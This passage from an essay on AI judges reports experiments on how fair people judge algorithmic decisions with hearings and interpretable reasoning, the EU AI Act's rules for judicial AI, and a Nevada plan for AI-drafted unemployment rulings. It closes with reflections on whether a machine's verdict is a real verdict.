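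The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John got a hearing, which with the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words. They varied whether the decision was interpretable too, meaning anyone could work out how much weight each factor had. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment used only the bail story.

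| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Effect of an algorithm deciding | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Effect of an interpretable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap in the second experiment is roughly a third of a standard deviation, about as large as the penalty for comfort that people think a machine wrote. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. This order is consistent with people objecting more to machines when the stakes are higher, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

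In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised fairness ratings by about 0.58 points, enough to close the gap between the algorithm and the human. So an algorithm that provided both should seem about as fair as a human who provided neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It is a good argument for using machines where officials now decide cases from written documents alone. The case for replacing a judge who already listens to people and explains her decisions is weaker, because she gets about the same benefit from doing so and still seems fairer than the algorithm.

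An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that it hadn't understood John or let him speak. If so, the gap might shrink as people see evidence that machines are accurate. This fits Volokh's view better than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's, although the researchers didn't ask whether it mattered that the judge could never be in John's place. The participants were also reading about a stranger, and the algorithm in the story made statistical predictions instead of writing opinions. The study was run in 2020 and 2021.

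Later work suggests that people object less to machines that help than to machines that decide. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People thought fully automated decisions were the least fair. They thought decisions were fairest when a human made substantial use of a machine's prediction, and less fair when a human decided alone. The American National Center for State Courts (2023) reports that both lawyers and the public are more willing to accept AI for gathering information at the start of a case, and suggests that search engines may have got them used to the idea.

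As with the identical CVs, these ratings can't show whether people are right to prefer a human. But the ratings matter more for courts than for comfort. People are more likely to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair, so a court that nobody trusted would do its job badly even if all its rulings were correct.

### Five minutes for a referee

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The Act doesn't prohibit such systems, but its preamble says that they should support judges, not replace them, and that humans must still make the final decision. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that came into force that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027.

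Requiring a human to make the final decision may make little difference in practice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if she agrees. If she doesn't, she revises it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

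The plan formally satisfies role-reversibility, because the referee who signs the decision could lose her own job and need benefits one day. But she can't reconsider three hours of evidence in five minutes, and signing is much easier than disagreeing. Volokh would say that if the drafts are good enough to sign so quickly, the state may as well let the machine decide. Someone who wants citizens to judge one another should be at least as dissatisfied with the plan, because the referee's signature makes it look as though they still do.

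Whether a machine's ruling is a real verdict depends mainly on the law, as a line call depends on the rules of tennis. Unlike a promise, a verdict doesn't require the machine to owe anyone anything, because the state can enforce it and correct it on appeal. If legislators gave Judge Robby the authority, its verdicts would be real even if it didn't understand them. A functional replica of a good judge would probably also weigh reasons, and so judge in a fuller sense, given the earlier assumptions about understanding.

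Whether the replica would experience anything is an open question. In most cases it hardly matters, since a judge can correctly decide who owns a fence without feeling anything about it. It could matter for mercy, or for whether the judge itself can be punished, if punishment has to hurt.

Someone who wants her deposit back is better off with an accurate machine that hears her case this week than with a human judge who hears it next year. A criminal conviction is different because it is also a community's condemnation of one of its members, and a machine outside that community can't take part in that condemnation as a juror does. An innocent defendant would still have good reason to choose whichever judge was less likely to convict him.
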